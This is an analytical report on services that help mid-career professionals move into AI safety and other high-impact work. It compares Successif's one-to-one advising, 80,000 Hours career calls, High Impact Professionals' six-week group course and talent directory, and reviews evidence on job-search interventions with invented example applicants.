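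Jacob was persuaded by evidence that is harder to fake. He and his colleagues decided to interview nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities. He also wanted to hear about efforts that showed commitment, such as organizing a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. A service that relied on this evidence would depend less on polished prose, but it would also favor people with more free time.

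### Visas, relocation and income

Moneer suggested adding a fourth factor to Gáspár's three, covering practical limits on what a person can do. He gave three examples:

- **Visa or citizenship status.** A person can be skilled, committed and well informed and still have no right to work where the jobs are.
- **Willingness to relocate.** Several senior operations roles had recently opened in San Francisco, London and similar hubs. Moneer could recommend fewer than 10 percent of his top advisees for them because the rest were strictly unwilling to move.
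- **Time without income.** Someone who needs a salary within one to three months is in a very different position from someone who can last six to 12.

If the relocation figure is typical, part of the shortage of operations staff is a shortage of staff who live in a few expensive cities or would move there. Employers could reduce that part by allowing remote work, without anyone training more people. But the figure comes from one advisor's comment, which doesn't give the number of advisees or roles, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

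Moneer was least sure about free time. He wondered whether people who are unemployed or on sabbatical, with 30 to 40 hours a week to spend on changing careers, make meaningfully more progress than people with a few spare hours a month. Gáspár thought they obviously do, perhaps with diminishing returns. More hours surely help, but a service needs to know how much, because if people with little time usually make the change just a few months later, it has no good reason to turn them away.

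### Two invented applicants

| | Marta | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 18 years in hospital operations in Warsaw | Six-year chemistry PhD, then four years as an analyst at a San Francisco bank |
| Knowledge of AI safety | One online course | Two years of reading and effective altruism meetups |
| Application | Plain answers in her own words | Fluent answers polished by an LLM |
| Right to work | European Union only | United States |
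| Relocation | Won't move because of her children's schooling | Will move anywhere in the country |
| Savings | Two months | One year |

Marta easily passes Successif's experience threshold, but Daniel has only four qualifying years and needs an exception. HIP would probably consider both experienced enough, and it is unlikely to count either one's current employer as high-impact. Marta might hesitate because HIP asks for people sympathetic to effective altruism, but HIP would want her to apply. Daniel's short career wouldn't count against him at 80,000 Hours, and his reading would help.

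On Gáspár's framework, Marta has strong skills but little context. Coaching and reading can fill that gap, so several months of coaching could be worthwhile. Daniel already has the context and may need only an introduction or two. His answers are weaker evidence of his motivation than their fluency suggests, but his two years of meetups are good evidence of it.

Suppose a research institute in San Francisco needs a director of operations. An advisor couldn't recommend Marta, who could do the job but can't take it, or Daniel, who could start next week but has never run an operations team.

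Daniel will probably find some job in AI safety sooner than Marta. If Successif admits the people likely to be hired fastest, it will choose him and report a better success rate, however much or little its advice helps. If it admits the people for whom its help would make the most difference, Marta may be the better choice, as long as she can find remote work before her savings run out.

### Who the filters favor

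People like Daniel have an advantage at almost every stage, even though nobody designed the criteria to favor them. Someone with savings can take time off to study, which then counts as proof of commitment. Someone who already attends the meetups knows which problems the field considers most important. Lateral Workshop lists financial risk, lack of free time and lack of networks among the main barriers for experienced professionals. It also says that employers rely heavily on in-group signals that don't necessarily improve anyone's work. A service that selects for the same signals would repeat the employers' mistake before applicants even reach an employer.

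Forms that ask people to describe their own strengths have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that gender, race and socioeconomic background affect how willing people are to draw attention to their achievements. Successif has seen women play down their accomplishments in interviews, and some of them presumably do the same on its application form.

An applicant who gives up a salary they could have kept shows commitment, but a parent with a mortgage may be just as committed and unable to do the same. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to expect established professionals to quit their jobs and take a large pay cut for a three-month fellowship with no guaranteed job afterwards. A commenter replied that this might be a good thing because it selects for people who are really committed, which is the usual defense of such hurdles.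 He then partly withdrew the point, since family commitments would stop some people however committed they were.

Moneer thinks practical limits should be the easiest factor to measure, but he is unsure how strictly to filter applicants on them because doing so sometimes seems to perpetuate structural inequalities.

These limits are a reason not to recommend Marta for a job in San Francisco, because that would waste her time and the employer's, but they aren't a reason to refuse to advise her. Advising at Successif can last for months, and in that time an employer may agree to remote work or a grant may replace part of a salary. Successif's scorers already recommend a track for each applicant, so they could consider visas, savings and location when choosing the kind of help, but not when deciding whom to admit. Whether they already do this depends on what Successif counts as a dealbreaker,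 which it should tell applicants before they fill in the form.

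## How one-to-one advising works

Suppose Successif admits Marta, the hospital operations manager in Warsaw who won't relocate and has two months of savings. It would match her with an advisor suited to her needs and background and expect them to work together until she changed careers, whether that took weeks or months.

### From the first session to the mock interview

Successif gives no fixed timetable for the parts of its service, but they have a natural order. Marta would probably start with a skills assessment, in which she and her advisor compare her strengths with what her target roles require. Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* warns against trying to learn everything at once and recommends looking for the few gaps that matter. Marta's main gap is more likely to be in understanding how AI safety organizations work than in understanding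 how neural networks work.

She and her advisor then make a career plan that fits her family, finances and location. They would probably favor remote jobs and paid freelance work over a long course. The advisor turns the plan into action items, such as writing to five operations managers before the next session, and later checks on her progress. Successif considers these checks central to the service because it thinks many people struggle without a clear strategy and someone to hold them to it.

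Once Marta starts applying, her advisor comments on her application materials, runs mock interviews and helps her prepare for conferences. She can also join a Discord community of people making similar moves, and Successif may tell her about suitable openings.

Much of the advising is emotional support. Successif's advisees worry about earning less, uprooting their families and losing autonomy in a more junior job. Many feel like beginners after being experts in their old field. Successif has also noticed that well-qualified women often apply for jobs below their level. When a woman doubts that she is qualified, advisors encourage her to apply anyway, since the employer will turn her down if she isn't.

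Successif says it doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Its advisors may make introductions, but they don't apply, network or interview on advisees' behalf, or tell them what career to choose. They aren't therapists, and they suggest that people who need deeper emotional support see a professional.

Successif leaves the work to the advisee so that she gains skills and confidence that last beyond her next job. It doesn't guarantee a job, which is realistic given that a single vacancy in the field can attract over a thousand applicants. Marta would be unwise to resign from the hospital just because Successif had accepted her.

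### Ikigai, aptitudes and permission

Ikigai is a Japanese word for something that gives a person a reason to live. Successif uses a version of the idea in which the ideal job is work that a person loves, is good at and can be paid to do, and that the world needs. The last condition also gives advisors a way to start comparing problems such as AI risk and pandemics.

As a list of topics for a conversation, this is sensible and hardly needs evidence. It is less useful for making a decision because it offers no way to choose when the answers conflict. For example, a lawyer might love teaching, be best at litigation and believe that the world most needs AI policy. Successif reports that the model helps advisors build good relationships with advisees, but gives no evidence that using it helps people choose better careers. The Japanese concept adds little support, since the definition Successif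 quotes includes neither pay nor the needs of the world.

Karnofsky's aptitudes approach gives the lawyer more guidance because it starts with her strengths. Successif tells people not to aim for one particular role unless they already have a direct route to a job where they would make more difference. Advisors judge fit by asking what feedback a person gets from colleagues and whether she enjoys the work and could keep doing it for years.

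Advising can lead to indirect career plans. Successif gives the example of someone who wants to audit AI systems but isn't ready for a top job. It might first help her find an auditing job unrelated to catastrophic risk, where she could build her skills and become a stronger candidate.

The general argument is plausible, but Successif supports it with reasoning and its own experience, not with data on how such plans turn out. The auditing example, which Successif published in 2023, also assumes there is time for an intermediate job. Anyone who now shares Rodriguez's forecast should probably skip that job.

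Successif's advisors also spend much of their time "giving permission", or telling people they may do what they already want to do. Someone may want to leave a corporate job, refuse an offer that collaborators are pressing them to take, or write to someone they admire. Successif says a surprisingly high proportion of people just need someone to say yes. Advisors then try to help them give themselves permission.

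The practice draws on transactional analysis, Eric Berne's branch of psychology. According to this theory, people absorb unspoken commands in childhood, such as "don't succeed" or "don't express emotions", and continue to obey them as adults. Permission is the opposite of such a command. Successif illustrates such commands with a child whom adults constantly hush and who grows up to apologize whenever she enters a room.

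Permission could help even if Berne's theory is wrong. A banker may not know whether leaving for an AI safety nonprofit is reasonable or reckless, and an advisor who has seen other bankers do it has useful information. Successif's evidence is its experience with its first 102 advisees, including in-depth interviews with 24 of them and a regular anonymous survey. Successif had no comparison group, so it can't tell how many people would have acted without permission. It could be many, because people who apply to a career-change service have often half decided already.

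Successif's advisors also have a conflict of interest when an advisee asks whether to resign, because the organization exists to produce career transitions. Its rule that advisees make their own decisions helps, but an advisee should still ask someone with no stake in the answer.

### Networking, portfolios and rejection targets

Successif's best-known practical advice, to get to know people in the field before sending out many applications, is probably also its most useful. If 500 equally good people apply for each job, someone who applies for 20 jobs has about a 4 percent chance of getting one (1 − (499/500)^20 ≈ 0.04). A recommendation that gave her a 10 percent chance at a single job would help her more than all 20 applications.

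Real applicants aren't equally good, so the advantage is smaller for someone whose record already fits the advertisement. Networking matters most for people like Marta, whose résumé doesn't show why she would suit an AI safety organization.

Successif adds that about half of US jobs are never advertised. It gives no source, and the figure covers the whole economy. But Zurek's caution about senior jobs missing from the 80,000 Hours job board suggests that unadvertised jobs are also common for experienced people in AI risk.

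One advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. The conversations eventually led to a referral, though Successif says other people need only a few conversations. Chapman, in *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, describes a similar effort. In 2023, when he was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant, he decided to work on existential risk. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours, or more than 18 weeks of full-time work, on courses, conferences, meetings with about 140 people and 21 job applications.

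Successif recommends building a portfolio because finished work shows employers what a person can do, and sharing it can lead to useful contacts. It suggests projects for this purpose and also encourages people to post regularly on LinkedIn or start a small newsletter so that others in the field recognize their names. It calls excessive study "productive procrastination". Still, a newcomer should do some reading before publishing, since an ill-informed article makes a bad impression.

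For people who find rejection painful, Successif suggests making it a goal. One successful advisee aimed for five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages each month. Another idea is a reward card that earns a celebratory dinner for every tenth rejection. The reasoning is that people can control how often they try but not whether they get an offer.

The easiest way to get five rejections is to send five careless applications, and a rejection target for applications could also encourage the mass applying that Successif warns against. Such targets therefore make more sense for messages, which take a few minutes, than for applications that require a long work test.

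### Moneer's career change

Moneer, the Successif advisor who commented on Gáspár's framework, was once a Successif advisee. His *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background* describes the move in unusual detail. He was principal of a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in evaluation and impact consulting before becoming an advisor at Successif in July 2025.

He logged more than 170 actions over about a year, or just over three a week. He divided his effort roughly as follows:

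| Activity | Share |
|---|---|
| Job applications and work tests | 40% |
| Building relationships | 20% |
| Study | 20% |
| Small projects and unpaid consulting | 20% |

These percentages are probably shares of his time, not of the 170 actions. Moneer's *To the Bat Mobile!! My Mid-Career Transition into AI Safety*, written partway through the process, labels the same percentages a "time breakdown". By then he had already held over 100 one-to-one conversations, far more than 20 percent of 170. His coach at Consultants for Impact, Edmo Gamelin, advised him to treat the percentages as a rhythm instead of targets.

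Moneer spent twice as much time on applications as on relationships. This doesn't necessarily contradict Successif's advice, because an application with a work test can take many hours, while a conversation may take half an hour. His example suggests networking heavily while continuing to apply.

Many of his opportunities came from offering skills he already had. In April 2024 he gave a short talk on nonviolent communication at a Consultants for Impact retreat, where he met Gamelin. That September he hosted a session on difficult conversations at an effective altruism conference in Berlin. One of his co-hosts, Simon Haberfellner, later became his advisor at Successif and referred him to his current job.

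In November he began mentoring the director of an AI safety organization every week. This led to a place on its advisory board, and he discovered he loved coaching. In early 2025 he volunteered as a facilitator on HIP's group program, which made him consider jobs in developing talent. The projects helped him work out which job he wanted and gave him something to show employers.

Ambitious Impact approached him about co-founding a charity for Islamic giving, but he declined because he wanted stable employment sooner than a new charity could offer it. In June 2025 an AI governance think tank offered him a job as a research manager, which he declined because of concerns about work-life balance.

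Moneer, who now works for Successif, is almost certainly the school principal in its list of successful advisees. If so, one of the two "research managers" it lists received an offer but never did the job. He may also be the advisee who talked to 100 people and the volunteer who helped four organizations, since his conversations, skills and advisory board seat match both descriptions. Several of Successif's success stories may therefore describe the same person.

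Moneer's log is a useful record of how much work a career change can take, but it can't show that the same approach works for most people. He warns that he may be making the path look more logical than it was, overlooking people who did the same things without success, and giving too little credit to luck and privilege. He was also on a career sabbatical, so he had more time than someone with a full-time job. He used advice from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and Consultants for Impact as well as Successif, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

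### The call at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours often speaks to an advisee only once. Before the call, the advisee fills in a document about what they mean by positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. Abigail Hoskin, writing as an advisor there, says people consistently rate filling in the document as one of the most valuable parts of advising. It takes about an hour, and anyone can do it without being accepted for a call.

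For someone early in her career, the call usually starts with her current situation. The advisor then asks her to ignore her skills for a moment and consider which problems most need work. They discuss where she could contribute, compare her options and write a plan with dates for the next steps. People who have already chosen a problem may spend more of the call on their theory of change.

Experienced people can also bring one specific question. The advisor can tell them which jobs are hard to fill, introduce them to useful people or give a second opinion on a decision. Advisors sometimes suggest that people stay in their current job. They stay in touch with some people afterwards, and a second call is most likely when something has changed, such as an advisee narrowing a long list of options to two or three.

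A reader of Hoskin's description suggested that 80,000 Hours hire advisors with more career experience. The current team includes the founder of a large global health charity, and 80,000 Hours advertised in 2026 for advisors who can challenge senior people in their own fields.

80,000 Hours and Successif differ most in how much they help with applications. Hoskin says that 80,000 Hours advisors don't usually edit résumés, review cover letters or practice interviews, because they want to help people improve the world rather than win "zero-sum competitions for roles". Successif offers this kind of help as a normal part of advising.

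Career changers often have relevant experience that employers don't recognize. If Successif helps Marta explain that scheduling staff on a hospital ward taught her to manage scarce specialists, the employer learns something true and makes a better decision. Application help is therefore more valuable for people changing fields than for people whose experience is already easy to understand. Hoskin has a point, though, if coaching only makes a weaker candidate look better than a stronger one.

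The difference in the number of sessions may be smaller than it appears. Successif's roughly 400 sessions with 200 people average about two each, which seems low for the "ongoing" relationship it promises. The average could hide a lot of variation, since the total would also be 400 if 150 people had one session and 50 had five. Some advisees may have just started, and advisors may help by message between sessions. But a typical advisee could easily have had only one or two sessions, and Successif should publish the median so that applicants know what to expect.

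The total is also small compared with 80,000 Hours, where one advisor is expected to hold 10 to 12 calls a week and would reach 400 in eight or nine months. Someone who needs a second opinion on one decision should probably start with 80,000 Hours. Marta, who needs help with several applications, has more to gain from Successif, provided she gets more than the average two sessions.

### What controlled studies have found

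In *Effectiveness of job search interventions*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2014) combined 47 evaluations of programs that help people look for work. Some were experiments and others used less rigorous comparisons. Participants' odds of finding a job were 2.67 times those of people in the control groups.

The figure of 2.67 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that participants were 2.67 times as likely to find work. Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who don't. If 30 out of 100 people would find a job without help, their odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.67 gives 1.14, which corresponds to about 53 people out of 100. If only five out of 100 would find a job without help, the same odds ratio raises the number to about 12.

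Liu and colleagues also found that programs with certain components worked better than programs without them. Successif covers all of these components, at least on paper, while a call with 80,000 Hours covers fewer:

| Component | Successif | 80,000 Hours call |
|---|---|---|
| Job-search skills | Application feedback and networking advice | Not usually |
| Self-presentation | Mock interviews | Not usually |
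| Confidence | Coaching and "permission" | Encouragement and a second opinion |
| Proactivity | Rejection targets and direct approaches to employers | Suggested next steps |
| Goals | Action items and progress checks | A plan with dates |
| Social support | Advisor and online community | Online community for past advisees |

The job-search programs increased employment only when they worked on both skills and motivation. This finding is the best outside support for Successif's mix of practical help and coaching. One of the researchers told Fox Business, in *Job-Search Training Yields Big Results*, that "skills" meant finding openings and presenting oneself well, not occupational skills such as computing. The researcher considered a lack of these job-search skills an important cause of failed searches. That view fits Successif's warning against studying too much, though someone entering AI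 risk work may also lack knowledge of the field.

The researchers also recommended involving a job seeker's whole family, according to *'Motivation enhancement' key for success in job training programs, study says* (2014). Successif knows that some advisees feel guilty about what a career change would do to their families, but it doesn't list conversations with partners among its services. These conversations could be a cheap addition for people like Marta.

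The programs helped middle-aged people less than younger or older ones, and many mid-career professionals are middle-aged. Wanberg, Kanfer and colleagues (2015) pointed out that researchers had rarely studied directly how age affects job searches and had usually just controlled for it. It is therefore hard to say why the difference exists or whether it would apply to employed professionals.

More recent research adds little about people changing careers. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work* (2026) combined 14 studies with 1,721 participants. It is relevant because advisors often work by video, but it measured psychological outcomes, and some of the studies had weak designs. A reader of Successif's 2023 announcement gave an example of why the choice of outcome matters. At the reader's past workplaces, people often felt that management coaching had improved them, but it was difficult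 to show that they had become better managers.

*Health‐improving interventions for obtaining employment in unemployed job seekers*, a Cochrane review, examined whether people found work. It covered 15 randomized trials of therapy, exercise and health advice, some of which added job-search training. More than half of the trials had fewer than 50 people in each group. The reviewers thought that people who had recently lost a job might need only a slight boost in confidence. Carranza and McKenzie studied skills training in developing economies and found that it raised employment by an average of four percentage points, or one extra job for every 25 people. Their result is a reason not to expect too much from courses, but the participants were mainly young or unemployed.

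Animal Advocacy Careers ran the closest test of these services, a randomized trial of one-hour career calls similar to those at 80,000 Hours. It also ran a separate trial of a nine-week online course. It found tentative signs that both helped, but warned that problems with the methods prevented firm conclusions. Another limitation is that the participants were interested in helping animals rather than in leaving senior jobs to work on AI risk.

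The figure of 2.67 isn't a good estimate for Marta, because the studies behind it mostly measured whether people found a job. She already has one and wants a particular kind of job in a field where few employers know her. The finding about combining skills and motivation is more likely to apply to her, because career changers also have to find openings, present themselves well and keep going after rejection.

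80,000 Hours could test its own advising more directly. It turns away many applicants, so it could choose by lottery among those it considers borderline, then compare the jobs of those it advised and those it didn't a year later. Suppose 20 percent would enter AI risk work without a call, and a call raised this to 30 percent. A trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Successif's 200 advisees are too few for that, but 80,000 Hours receives enough applications to find 580 people within a year.

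## The six-week group program run by High Impact Professionals

The Impact Accelerator Program is a free online course from High Impact Professionals (HIP). People might apply because they want regular support but can't get a personal advisor, or because they want company as well as advice. Participants meet weekly in small groups, and each writes a personal career plan. By the end, HIP wants them to know how they can have the most impact with their careers and to have taken the first steps.

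Each week, the course requires two to three hours of individual work and a 90-minute group meeting, for a total of 21 to 27 hours, not counting one-to-one calls with other participants. The 2023 pilot took 15 to 21 hours, according to High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2023). Both versions fit around a full-time job. The latest round runs from October 26 to December 6, 2026, and the organization won't start another until 2027.

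### From comparing options to acting on one

HIP planned to spend two weeks of the pilot on the ideas of effective altruism, two on ways professionals can do good, and two on whatever was stopping participants from acting. It now lists the topics as paths to impact, developing an action plan, and implementing it. Participants still read about how to compare ways of doing good, such as working for a nonprofit or keeping a well-paid job and donating. But the outline gives more attention to planning and no longer has a separate block on effective altruism, which suits people who already know its main ideas.

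In *Learnings from running programs for busy people*, HIP's executive director, Friedrich (2025), explained that the course gets people to act by starting with small, public steps, such as adding a mission statement to their LinkedIn profile or writing to someone at an organization they admire. Later weeks build on earlier ones, partly so that missing a week feels "more painful". The LinkedIn step could cause trouble for participants whose bosses don't know they are thinking of leaving, and they would do better to start with the private messages.

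HIP also encourages participants to pledge part of their income to charity, and over 20 percent make a new pledge. Friedrich's reason is that most career changes happen months after the course, while a pledge is within a person's control. That makes sense for people with a secure salary, but anyone saving to cover several months without one has good reason to wait.

The first group meeting includes one-to-one chats, so that people get to know each other before they discuss anything difficult. From the second week, the group holds what HIP calls mastermind sessions. One member takes the "hot seat" and explains her biggest obstacle or uncertainty, with the background the others need. The others then suggest ideas and actions.

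The group format should work well for problems common to many professions, such as a résumé full of jargon or a partner worried about money. It is less reliable for questions about AI safety employers, because a group of outsiders can easily agree on a wrong answer.

### A sample plan for an operations director

HIP released a public version of its Career Planning Workbook in 2025, so anyone can write a plan without joining the course. Friedrich recommends the workbook to other career advisors and their advisees.

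This example is invented. It follows the order of HIP's topics and draws on 80,000 Hours' *8-step career planning course*, a similar workbook in which readers generate long-term options, choose a next step, investigate key uncertainties and plan to adapt. Elena, the operations director of a publishing company in London, worries about AI risk, has four spare hours a week and joins the October round.

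| Option | Test | Deadline | Result that would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run operations at an AI safety organization | Talk to five operations managers, then apply for six suitable jobs | Conversations by November 22, applications by January 4 | At least one employer takes her past the first stage |
| Manage a training program for AI safety researchers | Spend ten hours helping a program prepare an event | December 20 | The organizers want her back and she enjoyed the work |
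| Stay in publishing, donate and join a nonprofit's board | Work out what she can afford to give and talk to two board members | November 15 | She can give £8,000 a year and a board wants her skills |

Elena also writes a decision rule, which she will apply on February 6, two months after the course ends. If an employer has taken her past the first stage, she will keep applying for operations jobs until the end of June. If no employer has, but the event went well, she will apply for jobs at training programs instead. If neither option looks promising, she will stay in publishing, donate, and review the decision in a year. She won't resign until she has a written offer of at least £60,000.

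The number of applications matters because a candidate can learn very little from a few rejections. Suppose a well-suited candidate gets past the first stage 30 percent of the time. Two applications would both fail 49 percent of the time (0.7² = 0.49), so Elena could easily give up on a job that suited her after two rejections. Six would all fail only about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

A confusing résumé could ruin all six applications, so this calculation is wrong to treat them as independent. Elena should therefore use her turn in the hot seat to ask whether people outside publishing understand what she does. The five operations managers can tell her whether an AI safety organization would care about that work.

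Writing the rule in advance also helps keep Elena from deciding based on her mood. In February she might want to quit after an unpleasant rejection, or keep searching indefinitely because she has already spent so much time on it. HIP contacts each group one and two months after the course, surveys participants at six months, and then sends reminders every six months. Elena could present her results at the two-month follow-up and ask the others to hold her to the rule.

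### Volunteer facilitators

Volunteers lead almost all the groups. High Impact Professionals had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in 2024 and 2025, so it could hardly have run the course at this size without volunteers. If a round had 72 participants in groups of six, the weekly meetings would take 18 hours, more than a quarter of the time of 1.6 staff working 40-hour weeks. That doesn't include preparing sessions or answering emails.

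HIP has since hired more people and automated some of the administration. Its *Claudifying program operations at HIP* describes a checklist of about 350 tasks for each round, of which an AI coding tool now mostly handles 11 percent. Rounds have grown from 30 participants in 2024 to more than 100. HIP says it assigns participants to groups carefully, which used to take its staff two days.

A volunteer may remember their own recent career change but not know the AI safety job market. HIP also credits a network of volunteer mentors for its work in 2025, but the 2026 course announcements promise one-to-one calls with facilitators and other participants, not with a mentor from the participant's chosen field. Someone who needs an AI specialist is better off asking for one before the course starts and having another plan in case HIP can't provide one.

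In 2025, 1.5 percent of participants dropped out, which would be about three people if the program enrolled the roughly 200 that HIP expected. Friedrich thinks careful selection helps, because strong participants leave when weaker ones join. She reports that the most common feedback after the first week is about the high calibre of the group. The low dropout rate suggests that participants find the meetings worth attending, although people who get through competitive selection are unlikely to quit a six-week course anyway. It doesn't show that the meetings lead to better jobs.

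### The Career Impact Track

In 2025 HIP launched the Career Impact Track, a self-guided version of the course that it calls a "more scalable complement". Participants use the free workbook, receive weekly reminders and are matched with an accountability partner. Someone could get most of this by using the workbook with a reliable friend. The track has no facilitated weekly meetings, so participants don't take the hot seat in front of a group.

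The pilot ran alongside the group course. When HIP reported on it later in 2025, it had led to 11 giving pledges but no confirmed career changes. HIP didn't say how many people took part, so the pilot's success rate can't be calculated or compared with the group version's. The lack of confirmed career changes is only weak evidence against the pilot, because it was recent and people often need months to find a job.

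The track may help each participant less than the group course does, because job-search programs with social support did better in the studies that Liu and colleagues combined, and the track keeps only a little of that support. But it could still do more good overall if it reached many more people. For example, if the group course helped 15 of every 100 participants change careers and the track helped three, the track would need five times as many participants to match it. These rates are invented, but HIP could measure the real ones by following both groups for the same length of time.

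High Impact Professionals (HIP) says that selecting participants currently limits how many people it can help. It is advertising for someone to create new programs, the first of which could be a self-guided program open to anyone. This suggests that HIP still wants a version without the group course's limits. Such a program would remove the selection step, but participants would be less sure that their accountability partners would turn up.

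### What participants say

The accounts below come from people who chose to write about the course. Someone who found it useless has little reason to say so publicly, so the accounts can show how the course helped particular people but not how often it helps.

The most detailed account comes from Chapman (2025), an urban planning consultant who began moving into existential risk work at 57. He completed HIP's course and also used Successif, 80,000 Hours and Consultants for Impact. He found all their help invaluable, including the values exercises, introductions and online communities. But he thought that just discussing his goals with someone would have helped, because every conversation left him with new ideas and more energy.

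Chapman criticizes none of the four services. He attributes his difficulties to both his own assumptions and a crowded job market. He had assumed that little of his experience would be relevant to such a different subject, and realized only around April 2024 that he should also look for jobs that used his general management skills. Of his 21 applications, 19 were for senior posts such as chief of staff or head of operations. All 21 had failed by about January 2025, and he was still looking that March.

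He also concluded that studying alone was necessary but wouldn't get him a job offer or a recommendation, so he had to talk to people and ask for help. This fits HIP's emphasis on action. But he used four services at once, so his account can't show how much HIP's course contributed.

Another participant, who took the course in 2024, recommended it in a comment on High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA*. The commenter called it one of the best things they had done in their career and said it had helped them move to more meaningful work, but didn't specify what that work was or which part of the course helped.

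### Using the course to move into AI risk work

Because HIP is cause-neutral, its course covers general career planning, and none of its published topics is specifically about AI. Someone who has already settled on AI risk can still find useful contacts there. HIP gives participants shared slides with everyone's goals and a short biography, and reminds them each week to book a call with someone new. If only 15 people in a round of 100 were interested in AI, a participant could meet them all during the course by speaking to two or three a week. HIP may also add sessions that participants request, including advice from recruiters. Its staff recommend some participants to employers, and some early graduates moved into AI safety jobs.

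The program's closest link to AI is the Entrepreneurship Track, which HIP added in 2026 for people who want to start an organization. The track groups them with a facilitator experienced in the field and connects them with incubators, which help new organizations get started. *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track* (Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean, 2026) reported that former participants had founded 15 organizations, working on causes that include AI safety. Some participants had gone on to Catalyze Impact, which runs an incubator for AI safety organizations.

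Chapman went to Catalyze Impact too, but he heard about it at a dinner during an effective altruism conference in London, which his Successif advisor had suggested. About 250 people applied, and roughly 10 percent got in. He spent around 15 hours a week on the program for five weeks, far more than HIP's course requires, and worked with AI researchers on real plans for new organizations. It convinced him that he could help found one, and he continued to work with Cadenza Labs, a group that researches how to detect dishonesty in language models.

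He learned about AI from BlueDot Impact's courses on alignment and governance. Successif told him about a vacancy for head of operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He didn't get the job, but the Centre later paid him to help prepare its budget. HIP's course may have helped him make better use of the other courses and contacts, but a newcomer who relied on it alone would probably miss much of the subject knowledge and many of the contacts he found elsewhere.

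HIP explains its breadth by saying that people can do good with their skills, money and networks, and that many of the best options lie outside nonprofits. It also attributes part of its success to covering both highly selective careers and ones with room for many people. These are good reasons to offer participants many kinds of action, but they don't explain why a course should cover many problems, since a course devoted to AI could also encourage people to donate, join boards and start companies.

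A better argument for HIP's approach is that many experienced people haven't yet decided which problem to work on, and a course that assumed the answer would help them less. Elena has decided, so she should take an introductory AI safety course before HIP's begins. She could then spend the six weeks on what HIP teaches, which is how to turn an interest into applications and conversations, and look for people in the group who can tell her when her plan is unrealistic.

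## Talent directories and matching candidates with employers

Besides looking for employers herself, as she plans to, Elena could join HIP's Talent Directory, where a recruiter looking for an operations director might find her profile before she has applied for anything.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) first tried recruiting for employers, offering to help a few organizations fill fully remote jobs. With a directory, employers do most of the searching, so HIP can list far more people than its staff could match by hand.

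### What candidates enter and employers see

High Impact Professionals (HIP) invited anyone who identified with effective altruism and wanted to work at a high-impact organization to join its directory (*Sign up for our Talent Directory*, 2022). HIP was especially interested in working professionals because it thought the community found them harder to assess. The invitation didn't mention any test of ability, so a profile shows that someone wants a job, but not that HIP thinks they would be good at it.

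High Impact Professionals opened its talent directory in April 2023 with about 600 candidates. *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* listed the information employers could see, including each person's preferred causes, years of work, availability, résumé or LinkedIn page, and how many staff and how much money they had managed. The last two fields suit experienced people, who can show at a glance that they have run a department. Another field, time spent engaging with effective altruism, puts newcomers to the movement at a disadvantage.

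After asking HIP for recruiter access, an employer can filter candidates by type and level of experience, cause, location and familiarity with effective altruism, and write to anyone who looks promising. Candidates who reply still go through the employer's normal hiring process. At launch, HIP kept separate lists of people who wanted to join a board, volunteer or start a project with someone.

Employers who don't want to search the directory can send High Impact Professionals (HIP) a job description, and HIP will suggest participants from its six-week course and other strong candidates. Course graduates can therefore reach employers through HIP's staff as well as through the directory, and the staff may know something about them that the directory's filters don't show.

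### Privacy for someone who still has a job

Elena's boss doesn't know that she wants to leave. In 2022 HIP let candidates choose whether to appear on its public website, and warned that a public listing gave them the least privacy. Elena should decline the public listing and appear only in the password-protected version for recruiters, which is much safer because her employer, a publishing company, has little reason to ask for access.

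It still isn't secret, because HIP reserved the right to pass candidates' details to partners that were recruiting for themselves or for others. HIP said it would use discretion and tell partners to use the details only for recruiting and not share them. Someone who already works at a nonprofit in the field runs a greater risk than Elena, since their own manager may have recruiter access.

Candidates can withdraw consent at any time and HIP will remove their information, but it can't delete a résumé that a recruiter has already downloaded. These terms are several years old, so anyone whose current job could be at risk should read the current form before signing.

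### "Top Candidate" nominations

A recruiter who filters for experienced operations people might still have dozens of profiles to read and little idea which candidates are good. To help with this, HIP labels people who did very well in another organization's hiring round, often reaching the final stage, but didn't get the job.

High Impact Professionals gives each employer a private link, which the employer sends to candidates it liked. The candidates decide whether to sign up, so the employer never hands over their data. Some employers have added the link to their rejection email for finalists, which takes almost no effort.

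The "Top Candidate" label is useful to employers because someone has already tested the candidate, but it is less useful when the new job differs from the one the candidate was tested for. Until 2025 most Top Candidates came from Charity Entrepreneurship, and someone who nearly won a place to found a charity isn't necessarily a good research manager.

In 2025 about 40 organizations had nominated over 200 people as Top Candidates, but HIP didn't know of anyone who had found a job specifically through the feature. HIP knew of 22 hires from the whole directory, and Top Candidates made up about 5 percent of its 4,000 profiles. If the label made no difference, there would be about a 32 percent chance that none of the 22 hires was a Top Candidate (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). Most of the nominees had also joined only that year, and HIP often hears about hires months or years later. The lack of known hires is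 therefore very weak evidence about whether the feature helps. HIP's later summary of 2025 reported more nominations and "early evidence of downstream hires and fellowships", without numbers.

### Listings and hires

HIP reports the directory's growth mainly by counting the people and organizations in it:

| Date | Professionals | Organizations | Professionals per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
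| April 2023 | About 600 | Over 20 | 30 |
| Later in 2023 | Over 750 | Over 100 | 7 or 8 |
| 2024 | Over 3,000 | 194 | About 15 |
| 2025 | Over 4,500 | Over 290 | About 15 |

The 2024 figures come from High Impact Professionals' summary of that year, and the 2025 figures from its successor.

These totals count listings. The 290 organizations may include some that asked for access in 2023 and never searched again, and the 4,500 people may include some who found jobs elsewhere. The ratio in the last column doesn't measure competition for jobs either, because one organization may have ten vacancies and another none.

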